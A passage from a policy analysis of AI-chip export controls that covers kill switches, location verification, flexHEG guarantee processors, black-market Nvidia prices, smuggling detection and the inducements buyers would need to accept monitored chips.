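A law could limit what the US government may demand. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the House's defense bill, though the final text may differ. The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a feature that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

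This wording means only that the Act does not order a kill switch, not that it prohibits one. The next few lines preserve the Secretary's powers under other export laws, so BIS could still try to make a shutdown feature a condition of a license.

The amendment gives the bank better protection against new demands on chips it already owns. Commerce would have to consider stronger features within two years and could later require them, but only when a company exports or transfers a chip. A new requirement would not affect a chip already running in São Paulo until the bank sold it.

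The provisions on data are more mixed. Commerce would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with privacy or data localization laws, and offer flexibility where those laws require it. But it could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips to supply that information. The amendment sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the record. It applies the confidentiality clause of the 2018 export control law, which shields company information from the public but lets enforcement agencies share it with one another. This protects the bank's information from competitors, but its directors are more worried about the US government.

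An outright ban on kill switches would be a stronger promise. Congress could repeal it, but repeal takes time and happens in public, so the bank would probably have some warning.

### Contracts

Nvidia could promise never to disable the bank's chips and to pay $25,000 for each one it disabled. In the earlier example, the risk of shutdown added $2,500 per chip to the buyer's costs. If the directors thought they had a 50% chance of collecting, the promise would cut that added cost to $1,250.

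They might reasonably put the odds lower, because sales contracts usually excuse a supplier for obeying its government. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued in Delhi. A local court can evidently put pressure on a supplier with other business in the country, but Nayara had already lost its services by the time it sued.

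A deposit would make the promise more credible. Nvidia could place $125 million, enough to cover all 5,000 chips, with a bank in a neutral country that would pay the buyer once independent engineers confirmed a shutdown. This would work well for a commercial buyer but much less well for a defense ministry, because Washington would be most likely to disable the ministry's chips during a conflict, when money could not replace them in time.

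### Guarantees that a buyer can test

Published source code lets the bank's engineers see what a program can do. Nvidia already publishes the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but the firmware inside the chip matters more. The engineers would have to confirm that the chip runs the published version, perhaps by compiling the code themselves and comparing the result. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects as possible models, including OpenTitan (a security chip design) and seL4 (an operating system kernel). But they warn that even experts can miss a subtle weakness in an open design. For example, the flawed random number generator that the NSA promoted was in a public standard.

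A feature that physically cannot disable the chip would be easier to trust. For instance, a small module in the server could hold a key and answer pings without any connection to the GPU's power, clock or memory, and the bank's engineers could check the wiring. But the module would only prove its own location, so a smuggler could leave it in Kuala Lumpur and send the GPU to Shenzhen. Preventing that would require a tamper-resistant enclosure around both, which is more expensive and harder to inspect.

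Another option is a chip that installs new firmware only if both Nvidia and the owner have signed it. The bank could then keep a version it had tested. But a smuggler could do the same, and would refuse any update that fixed a flaw in the location check.

The bank could also take some chips apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in depth. If somebody had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

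1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

At that rate the bank would test five of its chips. Destroying them would cost $150,000, or $30 for each chip in the order. Sampling is useful against a doctored batch but does little against a backdoor in the standard design. Every chip would have that backdoor, and the engineers would have to recognize it among the B200's 208 billion transistors.

The bank might also avoid electronic features entirely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits as one option. If Commerce accepted such audits, the bank could keep its chips off the internet and let an inspector count the chips. An offline chip can't receive a shutdown command, though one with offline licensing would still stop when its license expired.

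### Sharing control with other governments

If some chips must have a shutdown feature, several governments could share control of it. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and disabling a chip takes four keys. If the bank thinks each government has a 30 percent chance of agreeing in a dispute, and that they decide independently, it would put the chance of a shutdown at about 3 percent, compared with 30 percent if Washington alone had control. The real figure would be higher because allies tend to act together. Giving Brazil a veto would reassure the bank completely, but then the feature could not be used against any buyer that Brazil wanted to protect.

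An international operator could handle location data similarly, running the ping servers and telling BIS only whether each chip was in its licensed country. The cost would be low. CSIS estimates 100 to 500 servers worldwide, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is at most $2.50 per chip when spread over five million new chips a year. Governments would first have to agree on who runs the servers, and the bank would still depend on Nvidia for firmware.

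### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal tries to build the guarantee into the hardware. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this second chip a *guarantee processor*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments, or a buyer and a regulator, agree on a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run.
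2. They load the rule onto the guarantee processor as signed software.
3. The processor monitors the AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips it connects to, as Scher and Thiergart explain.
4. The processor reports whether the owner followed the rule, without revealing the model or the data. Under a stricter agreement it could block the prohibited work.
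5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

A flexHEG could protect privacy much better than ordinary workload reports, because the regulator would learn only that the bank had complied. But it can also inspect the bank's work and stop the chip, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the processor and the procedure for changing its rules.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would satisfy rival governments, because companies design them to resist less dangerous opponents and rush them to market. They would start with an interim standard based on current technology, then have an international body develop or approve a better one. Countries could design it together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to insert a hidden weakness.

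Rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly falsify a report. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. A worse problem for a buyer afraid of shutdown is that either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Having the device report disagreements and keep running would avoid this but weaken enforcement.

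The factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident inspectors from each major bloc, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and random assignment of finished devices to customers. Random assignment would particularly help the Brazilian bank, because the US government could not choose to send it a batch that had been tampered with. The international body would also have to register AI chips that lack the mechanism, or a country could stockpile them and ignore the rules.

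No such body exists, and rivals would have to cooperate closely to create one. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could develop fairly quickly once governments wanted it, but flexHEGs can't reassure buyers who are ordering chips this year.

### Weak features are easier to guarantee

The more a feature can do to a chip, the more a buyer has to trust whoever controls it:

| Feature | What might satisfy a distrustful buyer | What happens after a violation |
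|---|---|---|
| Audits only | An inspector the buyer accepts | BIS finds out at the next visit and can refuse new chips |
| Location pings | Public code and a neutral server operator | BIS finds out sooner and can refuse new chips |
| Workload reports | The same, plus proof that the reports leave out private data | BIS learns of some prohibited uses |
| Offline licensing | Permits that several governments issue together | The chip stops when its permit lapses |
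| FlexHEG | A jointly approved design, supervised factories and shared control of the rules | The chip can block the prohibited work |

Location checks may be enough for a bank that will want to buy more chips later, while shutdown features are most useful against a shell company that orders only once. BIS could therefore require only location checks from established buyers and expiring permits from companies with no track record. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce vary the required features by region and by company, although it would not oblige Commerce to require kill switches. The bank would have to trust BIS not to move it into the stricter group.

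### Whether any tracking feature harms trust

Critics think even location checks go too far. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip that "calls home" gives attackers a new target and could reveal sensitive sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the same chips go into American military and government systems, so a flaw in the feature could endanger those systems too. It also warns that someone who hijacked a kill switch could shut down a hospital's computers.

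Supporters answer that a location check can work with very little data. A reply to a ping contains no information about the model or the customer, and a server in São Paulo can show that a chip is within 500 km, which rules out China without identifying the building. Scher and Thiergart also count the option of revealing only a general location as an advantage over inspections. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that ping-based checks can protect privacy and need not let a government spy on buyers.

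The argument is convincing for a single check, but a series of checks from several servers would narrow down the location, and a log of which chips replied would reveal the size of a cluster. The operator would have to discard the precise measurements, and the buyer would need a way to confirm this. A licensed buyer's cluster size is not much of a secret, since BIS already knows how many chips it approved.

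The security objection is much stronger against shutdown features than against pings. A flaw in a shutdown feature could disable thousands of chips at once, while a flaw in the program that answers pings might expose a location or give an attacker a way into the server.

Critics also predict lost sales. CSIS expects chipmakers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to present themselves as neutral suppliers. It draws a comparison with sales of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. But those governments could buy European fighters instead, while no European company sells AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's. Rising costs also contributed to the three governments' doubts, and most of the F-35's foreign customers have kept their orders.

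The risk would grow if a neutral supplier appeared. In that case, Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American companies and enough competing foreign chips are available without such requirements. Commerce would first have to show Congress that its other export powers could not solve the problem.

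## Whether inducements can outweigh the value of unmonitored computing

Rearranging the buyer's comparison gives the smallest inducement that makes a buyer choose the governed chip:

*b* = *c* − *r* − [(*v*<sub>g</sub> − *p*<sub>g</sub>) − (*v*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub>)]

If the result is zero or less, the buyer needs no inducement. Market prices give a fair idea of *p*, rents give a rougher idea of *v*, and prosecutions give a little evidence about *r*. Nobody has measured *c*, the cost a buyer assigns to monitoring. The very high prices that people in China pay for smuggled Nvidia servers are a poor basis for estimating it, because they mostly reflect something else.

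### What the $2.8 million price measures

In November 2026, two sources described a $2.8 million figure differently. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, calls it a "chip markup". Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives it as the black-market price of a "rack" of B300s, a faster version of Nvidia's B200.

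The $2.8 million figure is almost certainly the full price of one server with eight B300s. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the US factory price of such a server at about $550,000, or roughly $70,000 per chip. At that rate, a full rack of 72 chips would cost about $5 million, so no smuggler would sell one for $2.8 million. Subtracting the factory price leaves a markup of about $2.25 million per server, or about $280,000 per chip.

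Prices rose quickly during 2026. The later price quotes below come from *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report.

| Date in 2026 | Asking price for a B300 server in China | Multiple of factory price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志 |
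| September | over $2.2 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | over $2.5 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Early November | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Stan |
| Early December | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The markup was much smaller a year earlier. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that sellers in China wanted 3 to 3.5 million yuan for a server with eight B200s, about 50 percent more than the US price.

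These are asking prices, and many of the offers may not be genuine. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s. He went to a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 other brokers outside, but not the owner. One seller would sell him a single server only if he ordered eight more for later delivery. After two months he had not closed a deal.

Rents also suggest that few ordinary businesses could justify paying $2.8 million for a server. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on an index that Stan cites. A server rented out 80 percent of the time would earn about $400,000 a year at that rate, before running costs. It would earn back a purchase price of $550,000 in about 16 months, but a price of $2.8 million would take seven years. A buyer at the higher price must either earn far more from each hour than American renters pay, or hope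 to resell the server.

### Why the markup says little about privacy

US rules bar the sale of B300s in China with or without monitoring, so companies there pay $350,000 for a smuggled B300 because they can't buy one legally. Paying that price would show that a company values freedom from monitoring at more than $280,000 only if it could buy a governed B300 for $70,000 instead.

The price history suggests that buyers were paying for scarce chips rather than for privacy. Between April and October the B300's asking price more than doubled, while its monitoring features stayed much the same. H200 servers, which Nvidia's location software doesn't appear to cover, tripled in price over the year. So did servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, which reached as much as $82,000 (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). If buyers were paying for privacy,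 chips that the software doesn't cover should have gained much more than chips that it does, but prices for both rose together as enforcement tightened and supply ran short.

The markup therefore limits *c* only very loosely. If the worst monitoring can do is make a company lose the use of its chip, *c* is between zero and $350,000 for a company that actually pays $350,000. A company with other secrets to protect could have a higher *c*.

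### Rents and the price of Chinese chips

B300 rents rose in China and fell in the United States after the Commerce Department's remote-access rule took effect on November 19. The B300 index had risen from $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell 7 percent to $7.19 by November 24. Data centers across Asia were offering American customers the capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese customers. Inside China, B300 rents have risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November, 方 reports. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but together they imply that Chinese rents rose by something like 18 percent relative to American rents in a few weeks.

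Chinese chips would need a large discount to compete on price alone. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon at 55 to 75 percent below that of Nvidia's H100. To match the performance per dollar of a $30,000 H100, they would have to sell for between $7,500 and $13,500, and even then they would use more electricity for the same work.

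There is little sign of such a discount. Press reports in 2025 put Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system at about $8 million and Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack at about $3 million. The Huawei system cost about 60 percent more per operation. Nvidia's prices have risen since, which has probably closed the gap in purchase price without making the Huawei system cheaper.

### How many chips smugglers move

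The best estimates of smuggling come from statistical models by CNAS and the research group Epoch AI. Tavenner explains that both start from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, then scale up to account for undetected ones. The total depends on the share of smuggling that stays hidden, which is hard to guess. If the known schemes moved 60,000 chips, the total is 120,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden and 600,000 if 90 percent does.

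Published estimates of AI chip smuggling have wide ranges. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a preliminary CNAS estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the model's assumptions. The final version, published in June 2025, had a median of 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tavenner quotes a figure of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, without a range. That figure fits the CNAS estimates if smuggling roughly doubled in 2025, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

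Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", even after investigators found B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom (Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). This may be fair for Nvidia, since 450,000 smuggled chips would be about 5 percent of two years' output at five million a year. But smuggling matters much more to China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Economist in 2025 that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of the country's capacity for training AI models.

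### The odds and cost of being caught

In the largest known case, prosecutors in 2026 charged several people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, Stan reports. At $40,000 per chip, that is roughly 60,000 chips, or about one in seven of the estimated 450,000. The other known cases are much smaller. In August 2025, for instance, US authorities arrested two people in California over shipments worth tens of millions of dollars.

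Using one in seven as the odds of being caught is partly circular. The modelers assumed a detection rate to reach their totals, so dividing the known chips by the total mostly returns that rate. One huge case also dominates the figure, making it a poor guide to a typical smuggler's risk. The charges came after the servers had gone, so the people using them in China presumably still have them.

US law allows up to 20 years in prison for each criminal violation of export controls, and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. To see whether that deters, suppose a neocloud buys 100 B300 servers for $55 million and sells them to a broker for half the Shenzhen price, or $140 million. It gains $85 million. If BIS catches it, it loses the gain and pays a $280 million fine. With odds of one in seven, the expected profit is

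(6/7 × $85 million) − (1/7 × $280 million) ≈ $33 million.

The neocloud breaks even on smuggling when its chance of being caught reaches 23 percent. Doubling that chance from one in seven to two in seven would turn the expected profit into a loss of about $19 million. Fear of prison makes smuggling less attractive than in this calculation, but using a shell company with no assets to seize makes it much more attractive, because the fine can't be collected.

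Liability also weakens along the chain of sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are liable, and BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting them requires an indictment and usually extradition. Within China, buyers face less legal risk than smugglers. In GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), the trade there is described as "just a market". Caijing, however, warns traders of legal risk on both sides, so *r* is low for a Chinese buyer but not zero.

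### Four buyers

The estimates below are for one B300, or enough other chips to do the same work. A B300 would earn about $120,000 if it worked for four years, its owner used it or rented it out 80 percent of the time, and rents fell steadily from $7.19 an hour by 25 percent a year. Electricity, space and staff, at 60 cents an hour, would cost $21,000, leaving *v* at about $100,000. That may be too low, since rents rose by 58 percent over the past year. If rents stayed flat, *v* would be about $180,000. For a buyer whose ungoverned alternative is also a B300, the error affects both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels.

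**A manufacturer in Germany** can lawfully buy the B300 and leave Nvidia's location software off, at the same price, because Nvidia requires the software only of foreign neoclouds. The governed and ungoverned chips are the same model, so the performance lead gives Nvidia no leverage and only *c* remains.

The checks should cost the manufacturer almost nothing. Even for the supplier, the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million in total, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If each chip carries $500 in administrative costs, a 10 percent chance of later workload reports that cost $12,000, and a 2 percent chance of a shutdown that costs $50,000, then *c* is $500 + $1,200 + $1,000 = $2,700, which is also the smallest inducement needed. The prices are fairly reliable, but the probabilities are guesses. They would have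 to be several times too low for the inducement to become expensive.

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and more than 45 percent in Malaysia. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia gets 40 percent of its revenue from Chinese companies. Nvidia's 49 percent cap on Chinese business would let it keep these customers, but it would need a US license to serve them on a large scale. Suppose also that BIS would refuse the license, so buying new governed chips would mean giving up those customers.

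If the neocloud replaces the Chinese tenants at a 20 percent discount, it loses 0.4 × 0.2 × $120,000 = $9,600 per chip. It is also warier of the US government than the German manufacturer is. If it sees a 20 percent chance of having to report workloads and a 10 percent chance of a shutdown, future demands and administration add $7,900. The total, *c*, is about $18,000. A 90-day wait for a license costs another $8,000 at current rents, which lowers *v*<sub>g</sub> to $92,000.

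The alternative is to buy B300s that are already in the region and keep the Chinese tenants without a license. Since the November rule, sellers have offered thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Suppose such a chip costs $80,000 because a new order takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. The neocloud runs a one-in-seven risk of blacklisting halfway through the chip's life, so *r* is about $7,000. The smallest inducement is then $9,000.

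Inducements could reach that amount. Removing the license wait would be worth $8,000, and an export loan on the terms described earlier about $3,000. But the inducement needed depends heavily on replacing the tenants. If new tenants get a 7 percent discount, equal to the recent fall in rents, it drops to about $2,000. If the space stays empty, it rises to $47,000. If BIS licensed the neocloud to keep its tenants, it would drop to zero. Governed chips may also be unavailable, since it was unclear in late November whether Nvidia's halt on server shipments to the region was temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

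Suppose a defense ministry wants independence from Washington, and its country needs no US license and can get Huawei chips. At the 2025 CloudMatrix price, enough Huawei chips to match one B300 cost about $60,000. They use roughly $7,000 more electricity than the B300, and adapting software might cost another $23,000, so *v*<sub>u</sub> is $70,000. American displeasure adds perhaps $5,000 to *r*. The ministry will therefore accept up to $25,000 in monitoring costs per chip.

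The ministry's actual *c* could be far higher, because the chips would be most likely to fail during a crisis. If it sees a 30 percent chance of a shutdown and would lose $500,000 per chip in military value, *c* is $150,000 and the smallest inducement is $125,000, which is well above the price of the chip and too large to be a plausible subsidy. A guarantee works much better. If shared control cut the chance of a shutdown from 30 to 3 percent, as in the earlier example with five governments, *c* would fall to $15,000 and the ministry would need no inducement. The $500,000 is barely more than a placeholder, so the ministry's row below could be wrong by a factor of ten. Tang and Tran find that tighter conditions on American chips raise counterintelligence worries and give governments a reason to build their own computing, which at least supports a high *c*.

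The comparison does not currently apply to a Chinese AI company, because the US government doesn't offer it a governed B300. If it could buy one for about $88,000, including the 25 percent tariff charged on H200s, and would otherwise pay $350,000 for a smuggled one, it would save about $262,000 by buying the governed chip. Even if the company expected a 50 percent chance of a shutdown halfway through the chip's life, *c* would be about $88,000, so it would choose the governed chip without any inducement beyond access to the chip itself.

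If the black-market price greatly overstates a B300's value to the company, and that value is only $100,000, the company's real alternative is Huawei and it would need an inducement of about $24,000. This case may describe the large companies better. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 cites.

Beijing could also block the purchase, as it mostly did with the H200. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing has tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China in August, when the first H200s arrived there. President Trump has said that he might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once newer chips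 are out, so the hypothetical offer may become real.

In thousands of dollars:

| Term | German manufacturer | Malaysian neocloud | Defense ministry | Chinese AI company, if sales were legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>g</sub>, work by the governed chip | 100 | 92 | 100 | 350 |
| *p*<sub>g</sub>, its price | 70 | 70 | 70 | 88 |
| *v*<sub>u</sub>, work by the ungoverned chips | 100 | 100 | 70 | 350 |
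| *p*<sub>u</sub>, their price | 70 | 80 | 60 | 350 |
| *r*, expected trouble | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| *c*, cost of monitoring | 3 | 18 | 150 | 88 |
| **Smallest inducement** | **3** | **9** | **125** | **0** |
| Confidence in the result | Fairly high | Low | Very low | Low |

### When the assumptions change

The next table shows the smallest inducement, again in thousands of dollars, if Western chips lose half their advantage, if the odds of being caught double, or if BIS issues every license at once.

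| Buyer | Base case | Performance lead halves | Detection doubles | License wait disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German manufacturer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Malaysian neocloud | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Defense ministry | 125 | 135 | 125 | 125 |
| Chinese AI company, if sales were legal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving Nvidia's performance lead over Huawei has little effect, because the manufacturer and the neocloud can both get the same B300 ungoverned. The lead would matter if a mandate put working location checks on every new Western chip. The manufacturer's alternative would then be an older or Chinese chip, and a lead worth only $3,000 would be enough to keep the manufacturer on governed chips.

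The neocloud is the only buyer that responds to detection or licensing. Better detection also deters it from the more lucrative crime of selling its servers to Shenzhen, as the earlier calculation showed. Location checks could help improve detection, because a non-working replica that fools an inspector can't sign a reply to a ping. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors such replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

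Removing the license wait would also take away faster approval as a reward. That hardly matters for this neocloud, which would then need only $1,000, but it would matter for buyers with a higher *c*.

An error in *c* matters more than any of these changes. If *c* were actually double the estimate, the neocloud's inducement would rise from $9,000 to $27,000 and the ministry's from $125,000 to $275,000.

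### The buyers who accept are the least worrying

The German manufacturer is the cheapest buyer to persuade, but it was never likely to send its chips to China. The neocloud is a real risk, and it can be persuaded only if it is basically honest. A front company that intends to smuggle stands to gain over $100,000 per chip and won't give that up for $9,000. The main reason to doubt inducements is therefore that they work best on the buyers who were least likely to misuse their chips.

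Supporters can reply that moving honest buyers to governed chips is useful anyway, because it leaves fewer ungoverned chips in circulation and makes the buyers who still refuse easier to notice.

The second half of that reply holds up well in a simple model. Suppose there are 1,000 data centers with 100 chips each. In 26 of them the owners divert chips, and all 26 refuse governance whatever the inducement. BIS can inspect 20 sites a year and picks them at random from those with ungoverned chips:

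| Honest data centers that switch | Ungoverned sites left | Share that divert chips | Diverters found in 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.6% | 0.5 |
| 800 | 200 | 13% | 2.6 |
| 950 | 50 | 52% | 10.4 |

The inducement persuades no diverters to switch to governed chips, but BIS catches five times as many diverters after 800 honest sites switch, and 20 times as many after 950 do.

This result holds only if BIS has a list of who owns ungoverned chips, and for chips sold through resellers it often has none. Diverters also have to keep refusing governance, but a clever one would accept it at a small, respectable site and divert chips bought under another name. Many honest owners can't easily switch, because Nvidia's location software doesn't appear to cover their Hopper-generation chips. If 300 of the honest sites were in that position, at most 674 could switch, and 20 inspections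 would find an average of only 1.6 diverters. BIS would have to offer those owners audits or a separate ping-based system like the one in the H100 demonstration that Transformer describes.

Cost is a bigger problem for the reply. Paying $3,000 per chip to move 800 sites would cost $240 million. If an inspection costs BIS $50,000, the same money would pay for 4,800 inspections, enough to visit every site almost five times. A cash subsidy is therefore a poor way to make smugglers stand out. The reply works much better for a license preference, which costs the government very little.

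The claim that inducements shrink the ungoverned market is weaker. Inducements would reduce the number of ungoverned chips outside China, but Chinese demand for them would remain. Tang and Tran warn that tightening one channel can push buyers into another, including smuggling, and events of the last month fit that warning. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total. After the November rule restricted that channel, the top asking price for a B300 server in Shenzhen rose from $2.8 million to $3.4 million, which increased the reward for smuggling one by about $600,000. The comparison is imperfect because the November rule is a restriction, not an inducement. Still, persuading honest resellers to adopt location checks would also cut the smugglers' supply, and the remaining smugglers would collect the higher price.

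### Numbers nobody has measured

The largest unknown is *c*. Surveys would help a little, but companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate when their answers might affect regulation. Nvidia could measure it directly by offering B300 customers a discount for turning on location checks and varying its size at random. India could do something similar with its computing subsidy. Nvidia's new terms for neoclouds also create a rough natural experiment, because they apply abroad but not in the United States. Researchers could compare orders from Norwegian or Japanese neoclouds with those from American ones before and after the terms take effect. Malaysia would be a bad choice because the license requirement began there at almost the same time.

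In China, the H200 is a better test than the B300 because licensed and smuggled versions both exist. If the same dealer sold both on the same day, the price difference would show what buyers pay to avoid the license conditions, although Beijing's import rationing would still distort that difference.

There is also little data on black-market transaction prices. Almost all published figures are quotes, and a quote from a broker who has no server to sell is very weak evidence. Court filings and seized invoices would show what buyers paid.

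Researchers could estimate the odds of detection using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose journalists have found 8 smuggling schemes, prosecutors have found 6, and 4 appear on both lists. If the two groups searched independently, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. If only 1 scheme appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 48. But prosecutors learn of some schemes from news reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so it should be treated as a minimum.

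The share of each type of buyer that diverts chips is also unknown, although the selection objection depends on it. BIS mostly inspects sites that already look suspicious, so its inspections don't show how common diversion is at other sites. A random sample of 300 licensed sites would be enough to distinguish a diversion rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. BIS could also estimate at least how much location checks reduce diversion from lawful buyers by phasing in the checks for randomly chosen shipments and later auditing shipments with and without them. Tavenner reports CSET's view that the exact deterrent effect of the checks is "unknowable", but this is probably too pessimistic.
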